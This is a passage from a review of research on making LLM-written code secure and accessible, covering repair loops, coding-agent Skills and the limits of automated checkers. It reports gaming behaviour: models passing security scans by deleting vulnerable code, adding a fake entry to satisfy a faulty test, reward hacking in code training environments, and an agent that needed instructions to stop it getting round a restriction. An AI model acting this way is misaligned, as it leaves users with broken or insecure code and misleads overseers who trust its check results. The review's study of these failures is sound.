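<a href="subscribe.html" style="color:#767676; background:#303030;">
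  <img src="sub.png">
</a>
```

The link contains only a picture without alternative text, so a screen reader has no name to read out. The contrast ratio between its two colours is also too low, at about 2.9:1.

AccessGuru opens the page in a browser and runs axe-core, which lists each fault with the affected element, a description and a severity. AccessGuru turns the severity into a score from 1 to 5. For contrast faults, it adds the colours the browser computed, because these often come from a separate style sheet. It then prompts the model to repair one fault at a time. In this example, the model names the link by adding `aria-label="Subscribe"` and changes the colours to white on #1A1A1A.

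Next, AccessGuru checks the repaired code. If any fault remains, or the repair has added a new one, AccessGuru sends the model a second request that explains what is still wrong. It then keeps the original, the first repair or the second, whichever has the lowest total score.

The new colours have a contrast ratio of about 17:1, far more than the rule requires. Changing only the text colour to #979797 would have been enough. AccessGuru prompts the model to preserve the design, but its score doesn't measure whether the model does.

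The security example is again log injection, this time in C code. SecGent, Al Mamun and Uddin's system, has to write a function that puts a visitor's message into a log entry. Before any code exists, a language model writes two tests. The functional test sends the message "Hello, World!" and checks the format of the entry. The security test sends a message with a line break and a tab, and checks that the entry contains neither.

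The first version of the function copies the message straight into the entry, so it passes the functional test but fails the security test. The model gets back its code and the failure message, but not the tests. It rewrites the function to replace line breaks and tabs with spaces. SecGent runs both tests again, and both pass.

Axe-core is a more independent check than SecGent's tests because people wrote its rules, whereas a model writes SecGent's tests and can make mistakes in them.

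### How much SecGent gains from feedback

SecGent first identifies which weaknesses matter for the task. A request for a logging function doesn't mention log injection, so searching the CWE catalogue with the words of the request often misses the right entry. SecGent therefore has a model describe a hypothetical vulnerable version of the program and explain the flaw, then adds that text to the search. It also searches plainer descriptions of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses and has a model rank the results. The five entries it selects include the weakness targeted by the CWEval task 89.1% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a direct search.

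These five entries guide both the code and the tests. SecGent allows at most two repairs, and it accepts a repair only if the repair makes a failing test pass without making a passing test fail. Let *f* and *s* be 1 if the current program passes the functional and security tests, and 0 if it fails. A repair with results *f′* and *s′* replaces the program only if

$$f' \ge f, \qquad s' \ge s, \qquad f' + s' > f + s$$

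CWEval's own tests then judge the final program. SecGent never uses them during repair.

| Model | Joint score, plain request | CWE text from a direct search | SecGent without feedback | SecGent with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.9% | 67.6% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 54.6% | 57.1% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% | 92.1% |

SecGent had the highest joint score for all five models tested. It averaged 71.6% across the four open-weight models, compared with 61.9% for the direct search, a relative gain of 15.5%. It also beat three programs that automatically improve prompts, scoring 19.8% higher than the best one for each model. CodeGuarder, which adds examples of vulnerable and repaired code to the prompt, did no better on average than a plain request because it broke about as much code as it secured.

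In the table, feedback accounts for only a tenth to a quarter of SecGent's total improvement over a plain request. It raised the joint score by up to 6.7%, or 4.8 percentage points for Gemma 4. The average gain was 2.6% for the open-weight models and 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the remaining improvement comes from telling the model which weaknesses to watch for, so SecGent is stronger evidence for specific prompting than for repair.

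Most of the successful repairs also fixed code that didn't work. SecGent accepted 291 repairs. By CWEval's tests, 71 of them turned a failing program into one that was both working and secure, and 66 of those 71 programs had not worked before. Only 10 repairs made a program secure without also fixing its function. Fixing function is still useful because security guidance can make a model too cautious. In one task, the direct-search version blocked header injection but also rejected the ordinary browser setting `en-US, en;q=0.9`, which is the sort of mistake a functional test can expose.

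Another 11 accepted repairs made good programs worse, usually because the generated test was wrong. One task was to produce the output of `ls -l`, which lists a directory's contents. The test wrongly required the list to include the directory's own name, so the model added a fake entry with that name.

A developer might also get better results by using the extra model calls to generate more programs. SecGent can call the model five times for one program, not counting the search. With all four open-weight models, five programs written with the direct search's CWE text were more likely to include a good one than a single SecGent program was to be good (79.8% against 77.1% for Gemma 4). Someone would still have to pick out the good program, which is difficult without reliable tests.

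Many coding agents can already run and repair their own code. Al Mamun and Uddin tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the tasks. When the prompt told it to verify that the code behaved as specified, 94.2% of its programs worked and 86.7% were also secure. A general request for security raised the share that both worked and were secure only to 87.9%, because fewer programs worked. SecGent scored 93.3% on the same measure. Running code is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't know which attack to try.

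### When repeated revision adds vulnerabilities

Repeatedly asking a model to revise code can make the code less secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request.

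| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds, presumably measured from an early round, since the original programs had none. In one chain of requests for speed, GPT-4o removed a bounds check in the first round and later wrote memory-handling code that an attacker could exploit. Requests for better security did the least damage, but GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard cryptographic functions with faulty ones of its own. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar result in 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o. Security declined 28.6% of the time even when prompts explicitly asked the model to strengthen it.

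Shukla and colleagues' procedure differed from SecGent's. They scanned the code after every round but never gave GPT-4o the results. Each new version replaced the previous one even if it was worse, and the revisions continued for ten rounds whether or not the code needed them. SecGent gives the model the test failures, rejects a repair that breaks a passing test, and stops when both tests pass.

Small risks add up when nobody rejects bad revisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rewrite has a 5% chance of removing a safeguard and that the model never restores one. After ten rewrites, the chance that the safeguard has gone is

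$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

SecGent's rule prevents this for any safeguard that its tests cover.

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied a repair loop that gave models real checker results but accepted every new version of the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform files, which describe the servers and storage that a cloud provider should set up. The Checkov scanner tested the files, and the models had up to five rounds to repair them.

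Over 5,968 runs, the share of checks passed rose from 73% to 83.4% in the fourth round, then fell to 82.6% in the fifth. In 13.8% of runs, at least one repair caused a previously passing check to fail. That figure includes checks that failed for one storage area but still passed for another. The rate was 3.3% when the researchers counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. Both rates include runs that needed no repair. Among individual repair steps, the corresponding rates were 24.8% and 5.2%.

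Most of the losses came when the model restructured the file instead of making a small correction. About a third of the lost checks passed again later. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round. Keeping the best version so far would also avoid the late decline, at least in what the checker can measure.

Hidden losses are harder to prevent. Agyekum and Santos cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden security loss from 12.5% to 20.8%. One possible reason is that a model rewriting code to satisfy a scanner can remove a safeguard that the scanner has no rule for.

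### Repairing web pages from a report

In FeedA11y, Suh and colleagues' repair method, one model first writes a page without accessibility instructions. A second model then examines the code using a checker's rules, the page's colours and other styles, and test procedures from WCAG, and writes a report. The first model fixes only the reported faults, to avoid the unnecessary ARIA that general instructions had produced. The review and repair repeat for up to three rounds, with an average of 2.4.

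The researchers took the report's rules from one checker and measured the result with the other. This makes the test harder because the model can't just learn to satisfy the tool that scores it.

| Average inaccessibility rate | Neutral prompt | FeedA11y |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AChecker | 0.347 | 0.292 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, AChecker | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4o, QualWeb | 0.105 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, QualWeb | 0.113 | 0.107 |

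FeedA11y did clearly better than the neutral prompt on AChecker, whereas every prompt that asked for accessibility had done worse. But about two-thirds of GPT-4o's gain came from the Django site, and on QualWeb its code was slightly less accessible than before. The repairs reduced contrast faults but added others, such as groups of links that weren't marked up as lists. A model wrote the reports, so it may have missed some of the remaining faults.

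Feedback from actual checker results produced a larger gain in the A11yn experiment, though training did better still.

Suh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wajdi Aljedaani and colleagues in which 88 developers had ChatGPT build websites. Of those sites, 84% had accessibility faults. ChatGPT then repaired about 70% of the faults in its own code and in existing open-source projects. That process was manual, but in 2026 Aljedaani's group published a framework in which several agents audit a generated site, repair it and repeat until the result is satisfactory. According to Huq and colleagues, sites generated with the framework were more accessible than those generated without it.

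AccessGuru gives better evidence of how much a second attempt helps. Fathallah and colleagues tested it on 250 faults from real web pages, all of which axe-core can detect. The table shows how much each method reduced the total severity score.

| Model | Best of three earlier prompting methods | AccessGuru, one attempt | AccessGuru, second attempt if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | 72% | 84% |
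| Mistral-7B | 13% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 44% | 49% | 74% |

Checking the repair and retrying helped the weaker models most, and brought Mistral-7B, a small model, almost level with GPT-4. AccessGuru also did better than the earlier methods on the first attempt, but its prompts differed from theirs in several ways, so the detailed report may not be the only reason.

The earlier methods sometimes removed a fault by deleting the faulty element. In one case, a page fragment with sixteen elements came back with nine, which a checker would count as an improvement. Fathallah and colleagues inspected the results by hand and did not find this problem in AccessGuru's repairs.

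AccessGuru also uses a model to look for faults that axe-core misses, such as an image described only as "image". GPT-4 repaired 53 of 55 such faults to the satisfaction of two experienced reviewers.

However, AccessGuru repairs separate pieces of HTML and doesn't yet put them back into a complete page, so repairs to a list and to an image inside it could conflict. Axe-core supplied the reports and most of the scores, so the 84% figure may overstate how much the pages improved by other measures. Contrast was among the faults that all three models often failed to fix, even when the prompt included the colours.

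### Finding the fault in a real project

In a real project, a model has to find the code that causes a fault before it can repair the fault. A missing label, for example, may be due to a mistake in a shared component in another file. *A11y-Bench* (Tschoner, 2025) collected 51 accessibility problems that developers had fixed in three open-source libraries of interface components. Three large open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai, tried to fix the same problems and between them solved only one.

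That result is weak evidence about repair loops, because the models didn't have one. Tschoner used a fixed procedure in which the model picks the relevant files, writes a change and submits it, and can't go back if it picked the wrong file. In 54.3% of attempts, the model produced no change. DeepSeek's model chose exactly the right set of files 15.2% of the time, and the other two models did so less than 6% of the time.

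Some tests also accepted only the output of the developers' own fix, so they could reject a different repair that worked just as well. Tschoner notes that the same procedure with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solves only about 9% to 12% of general programming problems in JavaScript and TypeScript. The benchmark shows how hard repair is when a model can't explore the project or learn from a failed attempt. A current coding agent can do both and would probably score higher.

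GitHub's *Building a general-purpose accessibility agent* describes an agent in everyday use at the company. One part reviews changes to interface code and reports problems, and another repairs them. The agent can use a large archive of accessibility problems that GitHub's staff have documented and fixed, which GitHub considers one of the agent's greatest strengths. The agent has reviewed 3,535 proposed changes, with a "68% resolution rate". GitHub doesn't say how it calculates that rate or how often the repairs caused other problems.

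The agent doesn't attempt a repair if the code is too complex or involves something that GitHub's experts consider risky, such as drag and drop or a data grid. Instead, it refers the developer to the accessibility team. GitHub had to add instructions to stop the model from finding ways around this restriction.

### Giving coding agents an accessibility Skill

Huq and colleagues tested whether coding agents would build more accessible websites if they had instructions for checking their work. None of the agents in their main experiment had run an accessibility check. The researchers collected thousands of accessibility Skills from GitHub and chose two popular ones. One was a general audit covering many WCAG criteria, with code examples and links to testing tools. The other covered contrast and included three scripts for checking it.

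Most Skills of this kind run only when the user asks for them. The researchers edited both so that an agent would load them automatically after building the site. They selected 24 of the original 90 websites, eight from each project, covering the full range of accessibility scores. Agents rebuilt each site twice, once with the general Skill and once with the contrast Skill, using the same model and settings.

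| Average for 24 sites | No Skill | General audit Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements that fail on contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both Skills improved accessibility by more than chance would explain. With the general Skill, 19 of the 24 sites scored higher and 5 scored lower. The meal planners gained 7.18 points and the travel journals 5.67, but the course catalogues lost 0.65. The contrast Skill reduced contrast faults on 21 of the 24 sites. No site with either Skill was fully accessible.

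The scripts made agents much more likely to run a check. With the contrast Skill, agents ran 166 accessibility checks, 157 of them with the scripts. With the general Skill, they wrote far more about accessibility in their reasoning but ran only 39 checks, and 13 of the 24 runs included no checks. But the two Skills did not differ significantly in their effect on contrast or the overall score, so some of the improvement must have come from the written instructions, not from checking and repair.

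Three blind testers also tried one site from each project, with and without the general Skill. They reported 38 problems on the original sites and 32 on the new ones. The new site had fewer problems in five of the nine comparisons, the same number in three and more in one. The sample is small, but the improvement appears more modest than the drop in contrast faults, as expected given that the testers couldn't see the colours.

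The general Skill reduced functional correctness by 19.01 points, and the contrast Skill by 3.17. The drop was largest on the meal planners, where the general Skill cut the average from 93.06 to 62.50. Eight sites would average exactly 62.50 if five passed every test and three failed every test. The travel journals averaged exactly 87.50, which would fit one complete failure in eight. These averages suggest that the Skill broke a few sites completely and left most of the others intact, though other combinations of scores could produce them. If so, even a brief functional test after the last repair would have caught much of the damage.

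The Skills also raised token use by 53% and 41%. That may be acceptable for a site that people will use for years, but a developer who pays for the extra tokens and gets a broken meal planner is unlikely to leave the Skill on.

### How a better description can break voice control

Some repairs with the general Skill introduced a fault under success criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name. This criterion requires the name of a control in the code to include the words that appear on the screen. Consider an invented example from a course catalogue, where each week has a button marked "View":

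```html
<button aria-label="Open the lecture notes for week 3">View</button>
```

A blind student who hears "View" a dozen times can't tell the buttons apart, so the agent's label helps by identifying what each one opens. But the label leaves out the word "View", so a voice command to click "View" may fail. Changing it to "View the lecture notes for week 3" works for both the blind student and someone using voice control.

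Huq and colleagues found that agents in several runs wrote more descriptive labels that left out the visible words. They recommend using ordinary HTML where possible and rerunning the audit after every repair. IBM's checker has a rule for this fault, so a second run could find it, but an agent that only checks whether every button has a name would miss it.

SecGent's rule for accepting repairs could help with both this fault and the broken websites. Before keeping a repair, an agent would run the full accessibility audit and the site's functional tests, and restore the previous version if either result got worse. Huq and colleagues call for tests of this kind, but their experiment didn't include them, so it is unclear how much of the accessibility gain would remain under this rule.

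## Whether passing the checks means meeting the standard

Researchers judged all three remedies largely with automated checks. Some of the remedies also use such checks to train a model or to decide when a repair is finished. If a checker misses a fault, the fault stays in the code and researchers count that code as a success.

### What security scanners miss

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, gave GitHub Copilot 130 unfinished Python programs, each designed to invite a particular weakness. CodeQL found the intended weakness in 24 of the completed programs (18.46%) and Bandit found it in 14 (10.77%). The researchers found it in 96 (73.84%) when they read the code themselves. Results for InCoder, an open-source model, were similar.

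The comparison should have favoured CodeQL, if anything, because 36 of the prompts came from its documentation. But an alarm counted only if it identified the targeted weakness, and the scanners probably lack rules for many of the 75 weaknesses the prompts covered.

Even when a scanner has a rule for a flaw, the rule can be narrow. For example, a program might trust any web address that contains a trusted site's name, so an attacker can get past the check with a longer address that includes the name. CodeQL's rule for this mistake looks for a few Python operations that programmers often use for the comparison, such as `startswith`. Peng and colleagues show that the rule catches two flawed programs that use these operations but misses slight variations on them.

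Some detectors do better. CyberSecEval's detector finds 79% of manually labelled flaws, according to a figure that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) ran three scanners on the same programs and got very different results. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder's security training, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. They then read a random sample of programs that Mistral-7B had written with SVEN, and compared their verdicts with those of the scanners and two language models. An earlier version of the paper, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), gives results for 42 programs, half of them flawed.

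| Judge | Flawed programs caught (of 21) | Sound programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Both programs that CodeQL flagged were flawed, so its warnings deserve attention. Passing the scan was very weak evidence that a program was sound, because 19 of the 40 programs that passed (47.5%) were flawed, compared with 50% of all the programs scanned.

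The language models erred in the other direction. Llama called every program vulnerable, so it missed no vulnerable programs but didn't help developers tell them from safe ones. Qwen reported that one program leaked sensitive data through its log, although the program didn't log anything. The sample is small and comes from one model with one security method, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

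### Programs made secure by deleting code

Dai and colleagues' main experiment covered 2,341 Python tasks and four methods: SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec. PromSec works from outside the model. It scans the model's code, uses a separate neural network to repair any problems the scanner finds, and then has the model write a better prompt from the repaired code. It repeats this until the scanner finds no problems.

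These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model PromSec's developers used, on a set of 1,140 tasks called BigCodeBench:

| | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit finds no vulnerability | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Bearer finds no vulnerability | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Works, and no scanner finds a vulnerability | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Bandit or Bearer alone would have shown a gain of about nine points, but the joint score fell by almost eight. With GPT-4o, the joint score fell by only two points, which could be due to chance.

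Across the models on BigCodeBench, an average of 42% of the programs that had been both working and secure stopped working once a security method was applied. In the worst combinations of model and method, the figure was between 77% and 84%. Some of these programs might have failed on any second attempt, since a model doesn't solve the same tasks each time. But Dai and colleagues inspected 183 programs by DeepSeek-Coder in which a method had removed a vulnerability from working code and broken it. By their percentages, the method had just deleted the vulnerable lines in about 143 of the 183. For one method, PromSec, the share was 92%.

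In one of these tasks, the model had to create several text files, each containing a random digit. The original program worked but didn't check the folder name it received, so a malicious name could make it write files outside the permitted folder. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote little more than the imports and the first line of the function, so the program avoided the security flaw only because it didn't write any files.

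CodeGuard+ raised the joint score for CodeLlama and Mistral on BigCodeBench, partly because the researchers chose its instructions based on the vulnerabilities that scanners had already found in each model's code.

### The audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose tests cover functionality and security. It also used CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o to evaluate the programs. The percentages below are shares of all the programs requested.

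| Method | CodeQL: secure | Bandit: secure | GPT-4o: secure | Passes the tests | Does not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL's figures are 7 to 21 times as high as the joint scores. Tessa and colleagues describe this as static analysers overestimating security. That criticism is fair when someone presents the analysers' output as the result of a security method, but it is a little harsh as a description of the tools themselves, which aren't designed to check whether a program works.

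According to the paper's summary, 37% to 60% of the outputs rated secure did not work. The table's percentages are of all requests, including those for which the model returned nothing. SVEN returned a program for 79.4% of requests and one that didn't run correctly for 46%, so 58% of the programs it wrote didn't run correctly.

The audit's main comparison doesn't show how much of this failure the security methods caused, because it leaves out the untreated models, some of which were weak to begin with. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model solved 14% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt without SVEN and 11.7% with it. Dai and colleagues compared each method with the untreated model, so their study is better evidence that the methods themselves break code.

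Two of PromSec's failures show how different the broken programs can be. One function was meant to read data from a web request, but it treated the request as a different kind of object and crashed as soon as it ran. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the function secure. Another task required a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec produced a script that created a good key but never defined the function, so the tests could not call it. A developer could fix the script quickly, but it scores the same as the program that crashes.

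Tessa and colleagues also changed the comments in the requests without changing the tasks. Some versions were informal, some had fewer comments, and others included misleading remarks about security. In a repeat of SVEN's original test, CodeQL rated 93.7% of programs secure before the changes, and that share fell by as much as 13 points after them. SafeCoder's share fell from 89.0% to 80.6% at worst.

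Bandit rated 88% of PromSec's programs secure, and every rewording of its input raised that figure, in one case to 98%. The researchers suggest that confusing input leads to more rounds of repair, each giving PromSec another chance to satisfy the scanner. When they also tested function under two of the rewordings, CodeQL passed more than 99% of the programs, but the share that didn't run correctly rose from 60% to 71% with one rewording and 76% with the other.

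According to the paper, joint scores under these two rewordings "collapse" to between 3% and 17%. Those scores can't be right, because they are supposed to count only programs that pass the tests and also satisfy CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o, yet they are higher than the share that passes the tests. They also show PromSec's joint score rising slightly under one rewording, from 15.5% to 17.6%. Joint scores based on the tests alone are more believable and lower, at 3.0% to 13.3% with the original wording and 1.3% to 4.8% with the new wordings.

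### How much of WCAG a machine can test

Published estimates of how much of WCAG a checker can test range from under a third to more than 80%, mostly because they count different things.

The *Accessibility Coverage Report* from Deque, the company behind axe-core, analysed more than 2,000 accessibility audits that combined automated and manual testing. The automated tests found problems under 16 of the 50 success criteria in WCAG 2.1 at Levels A and AA, or 32%. But they fully covered an average of 57% of the individual problems in an audit, according to Deque's *Automated testing study identifies 57 percent of digital accessibility issues*.

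Both can be true, as an invented example shows. A page has twelve pale captions, a misleading image description, an unhelpful error message and a confusing heading. A checker that finds only the captions has found 12 of the 15 problems, or 80%, but under only one of the four criteria that the page breaks. A developer can use the share of problems found to estimate how much of the work a tool will find, but the share of criteria is a better guide to whether a clean report means conformance, because a single failure under any criterion makes a page fail WCAG.

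Roselli (2022), in *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, describes a presentation slide on which Deque's 57% falls to 31% once criterion 4.1.1, a rule about malformed code that WCAG has since dropped, is struck out. A drop that large is hard to explain. Criterion 4.1.1 ranks fourth in Deque's list of the criteria with the most problems, so it can't account for more than a quarter of the total. Even if it accounted for exactly a quarter, and automated tests had found every instance, removing it would leave (57 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 43%.

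The highest figure includes human work. Deque (2022) says its "semi-automated" approach, in which software guides a person through the manual tests, can stop over 80% of problems during development. A model in training, or an agent repairing its own page unattended, has no person to do those tests.

Independent testing can give a much lower figure. Roselli (2025), in *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat*, compared several tools with a manual review. The review found almost seven and a half times as many problems as the best tool, across three times as many criteria, which means the best tool found about 13% of the problems. The result depends on the pages and the reviewer, and a careful specialist will find problems that a routine audit doesn't. Deque has an interest in a high figure because it sells accessibility testing tools, and accessibility consultants have an interest in a low one because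 they are paid to find what the tools miss.

A checker counts as covering a criterion if even one of its rules touches on it, and that rule may test only a small part of the criterion. These estimates can therefore be consistent with the study of 90 vibe-coded websites, whose three checkers together seem to cover about 40 criteria. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of error messages. WCAG requires a form to identify a mistake and describe it to the user, and the paper points out that a checker would have to understand what counts as an explanation.

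### A description that exists and one that helps

Consider three versions of an image on an invented museum's contact page:

```html
<img src="map.png">
<img src="map.png" alt="image">
<img src="map.png" alt="Map: the entrance is on Mill Lane, behind the library">
```

Axe-core reports the missing description in the first line and accepts the other two. For a blind visitor, the second line is no better than the first, and only the third helps them find the door. *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* (Calò, Gurita and De Russis, 2026) looked for faults of this kind in 300 pages written by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, with the same three models as judges.

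The paper reports 541 faults that an automated checker would pass, or nearly two per page. The most common were buttons with generic labels (27%) and vague links such as "Read more" (26%), followed by poor image descriptions (20%). The count is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,086. Some of the faults also don't break WCAG. Criterion 2.4.4 lets the surrounding text make a link's purpose clear, so "Read more" at the end of a paragraph about opening hours may be acceptable.

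To test how reliable the judges were, Calò and colleagues made 721 pages with one planted fault each. Gemini found 92% of the faults, Claude 84% and GPT-4o 80%. On average, the judges caught 95% of the bad image descriptions but only 68% of the headings that didn't match the text below them, and GPT-4o missed about half of those headings.

Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Four researchers with accessibility training also judged 324 elements from nine pages, and they often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with the researchers as much as the researchers agreed with each other. Disagreements involved cases such as a button marked "Submit" on a page with only one form, or a logo described as "company logo".

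Two reviewers would almost always agree about an image with no description. Whether a description is good enough is partly a matter of opinion, and using a model as the judge doesn't remove the disagreement. A model judge could still be very useful for clear cases, such as `alt="image"`.

### What three blind testers found

The study of vibe-coded websites is one of the few in which people with disabilities used what the coding agent built. Huq and colleagues recruited three blind testers through a mailing list for blind and visually impaired professionals. Each tester used two versions each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal. The agent had built one version without help and the other with the general accessibility Skill. The testers did the same tasks on both versions, such as creating a recipe, and then described the problems they met. Each cell in the last two columns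 gives three numbers, which are the problem counts for the first, second and third testers.

| Site | Faulty elements found by checkers, no Skill | Problems reported, no Skill | Problems reported, with Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

The Skill version did better in five of the nine comparisons, the same in three and worse in one, though practice on one version may have made the other easier to use.

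Among the sites without the Skill, the checkers found the most faulty elements in the travel journal, where the testers had the least trouble. The meal planner had fewer faulty elements but about three times as many reported problems. Some of this is expected, since a blind visitor doesn't notice pale text, and a planner full of forms offers more chances to get stuck. All three sites came from the best-scoring quarter for their project, yet these testers still had two to ten problems each.

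Blind testers can't represent everyone WCAG is meant to help. The mismatched button names that some agents introduced with the Skill, for example, mainly affect people who use voice control. Testing with people who have low vision would show whether better contrast made the pages easier to read.

### When the checker becomes the target

Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and a repair loop stops once the checker accepts the code. Neither process distinguishes between code that fulfills a rule's purpose and code that only passes its test, so a model can produce the second kind without intending to cheat.

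The mathematics of reward training shows what to expect. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. If *r* is the reward for an output *y* and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep the ratio they started with. In an invented example, a model leaves out an image's description 50% of the time, writes a useless one 30% of the time and writes a helpful one 20% of the time. A strong enough reward for including any description removes nearly all the omissions. The useless and helpful descriptions keep their ratio of three to two, so about 60% of images now have a useless description and about 40% have a helpful one. The checker's pass rate rises from 50% to nearly 100%. The share of images with helpful descriptions also roughly doubles,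 which is a real benefit, but most images still lack a description that a blind visitor can use, and the checker now reports almost none of them.

Calò and colleagues warn that training on axe-core scores may have this effect. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model such as A11yn's writes emptier descriptions after training.

PromSec is the clearest published example in security of code passing the checks without meeting the standard. Its loop ends when the scanner reports no problems, and deleting the risky code is enough to meet that condition.

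A reward can also miss whole categories of fault. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) rewards a model for passing tests and subtracts a penalty for serious findings from Bandit. OpenSSF lists no Bandit rule for log injection, so a program that lets visitors forge log entries would probably escape the penalty. Wu and colleagues supply SecCoderX's vulnerability detector with the name of the weakness that each request was designed to elicit. This makes that weakness easier to detect, but the detector may be more likely to miss other flaws in the same program.

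Designers who look for loopholes in these checks find them. The automated auditor in *When Interfaces Speak* showed that programs could earn a good quality score even if they referenced icons that didn't exist or contained badly labelled forms. The revised reward has a separate check for missing icons, and its accessibility factor covers the forms. *ReLook* (2025), which trains a model to write web pages using another model's assessment of screenshots, gives no reward if any required screenshot fails. This rule guards against plausible but broken code, which might otherwise score too well.

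Wrong solutions can pass functional tests too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for such solutions and found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software repair tasks, and for 9 of 112 tasks in another set, DeepSWE. The researchers also checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE solutions from public leaderboards and found that only 12 were wrong. A joint score is safer than a scanner's result alone, but its reliability still depends on both sets of tests.

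### Why partial checks are still worth running

Checkers are still worth using despite these limits. If Deque's count is roughly right, a free tool finds about half of the accessibility problems on a typical site in seconds, and it can be rerun after each change. A machine can exactly measure low contrast, the fault that all 90 vibe-coded websites shared. Fixing everything axe-core reports helps many visitors, even if the page still fails WCAG.

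WebAIM found that six kinds of error make up 96% of those its checker detected, but this figure doesn't measure how common errors the checker can't detect are. Deque's audits are better evidence of that because they included manual testing.

The case is weaker in security. A low-contrast caption inconveniences some readers, but an attacker may need only one missed vulnerability, so fixing nine out of ten doesn't necessarily make a program 90% safer. Scanners are still useful for finding known mistakes in large amounts of code. In both fields, a warning is usually worth investigating, but the absence of warnings is weak evidence that the code is free of faults the tool has no rule for.

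### What a fair test of a remedy has to measure

A study should first test the same model without the remedy, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts. It should then test each output for both function and either security or accessibility. Requests that produce no code have to count as failures, or a method could improve its score by producing code only for easy requests.

The final judge should be different from the tool that trained the model or guided the repairs. Tessa and colleagues recommend combining several scanners, a language model and executable tests, and failing a program if any of them flags it. That rule can go badly wrong with a poor judge. It would have rejected every program in Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample, because Llama flagged them all. For security, it is better to attack the working programs, as CWEval does, because a program then fails only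 if it misbehaves. However, an attack test usually targets one weakness, so researchers also have to look for new weaknesses that the remedy introduced.

People should read a random sample of the outputs that passed. If a checker passes a share *p* of the outputs, and reviewers find that a share *h* of the passes are hollow, the share that really meets the standard is about

$$p\,(1 - h)$$

In the image-description example, *p* rises from 50% to 100% and *h* stays at 60%, so the true share rises from 20% to 40%. The measured gain is 50 points, but the real gain is 20. Researchers need to estimate *h* both before and after the remedy, because training on the checker could raise it.

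Results should also hold when the request is worded differently, since most developers don't write like benchmark designers. For accessibility, people with different disabilities should attempt real tasks. The study should record whether they finish as well as how many problems they report, because a visitor who meets four small annoyances but saves the recipe is better off than one who can't save it because a single button doesn't work.
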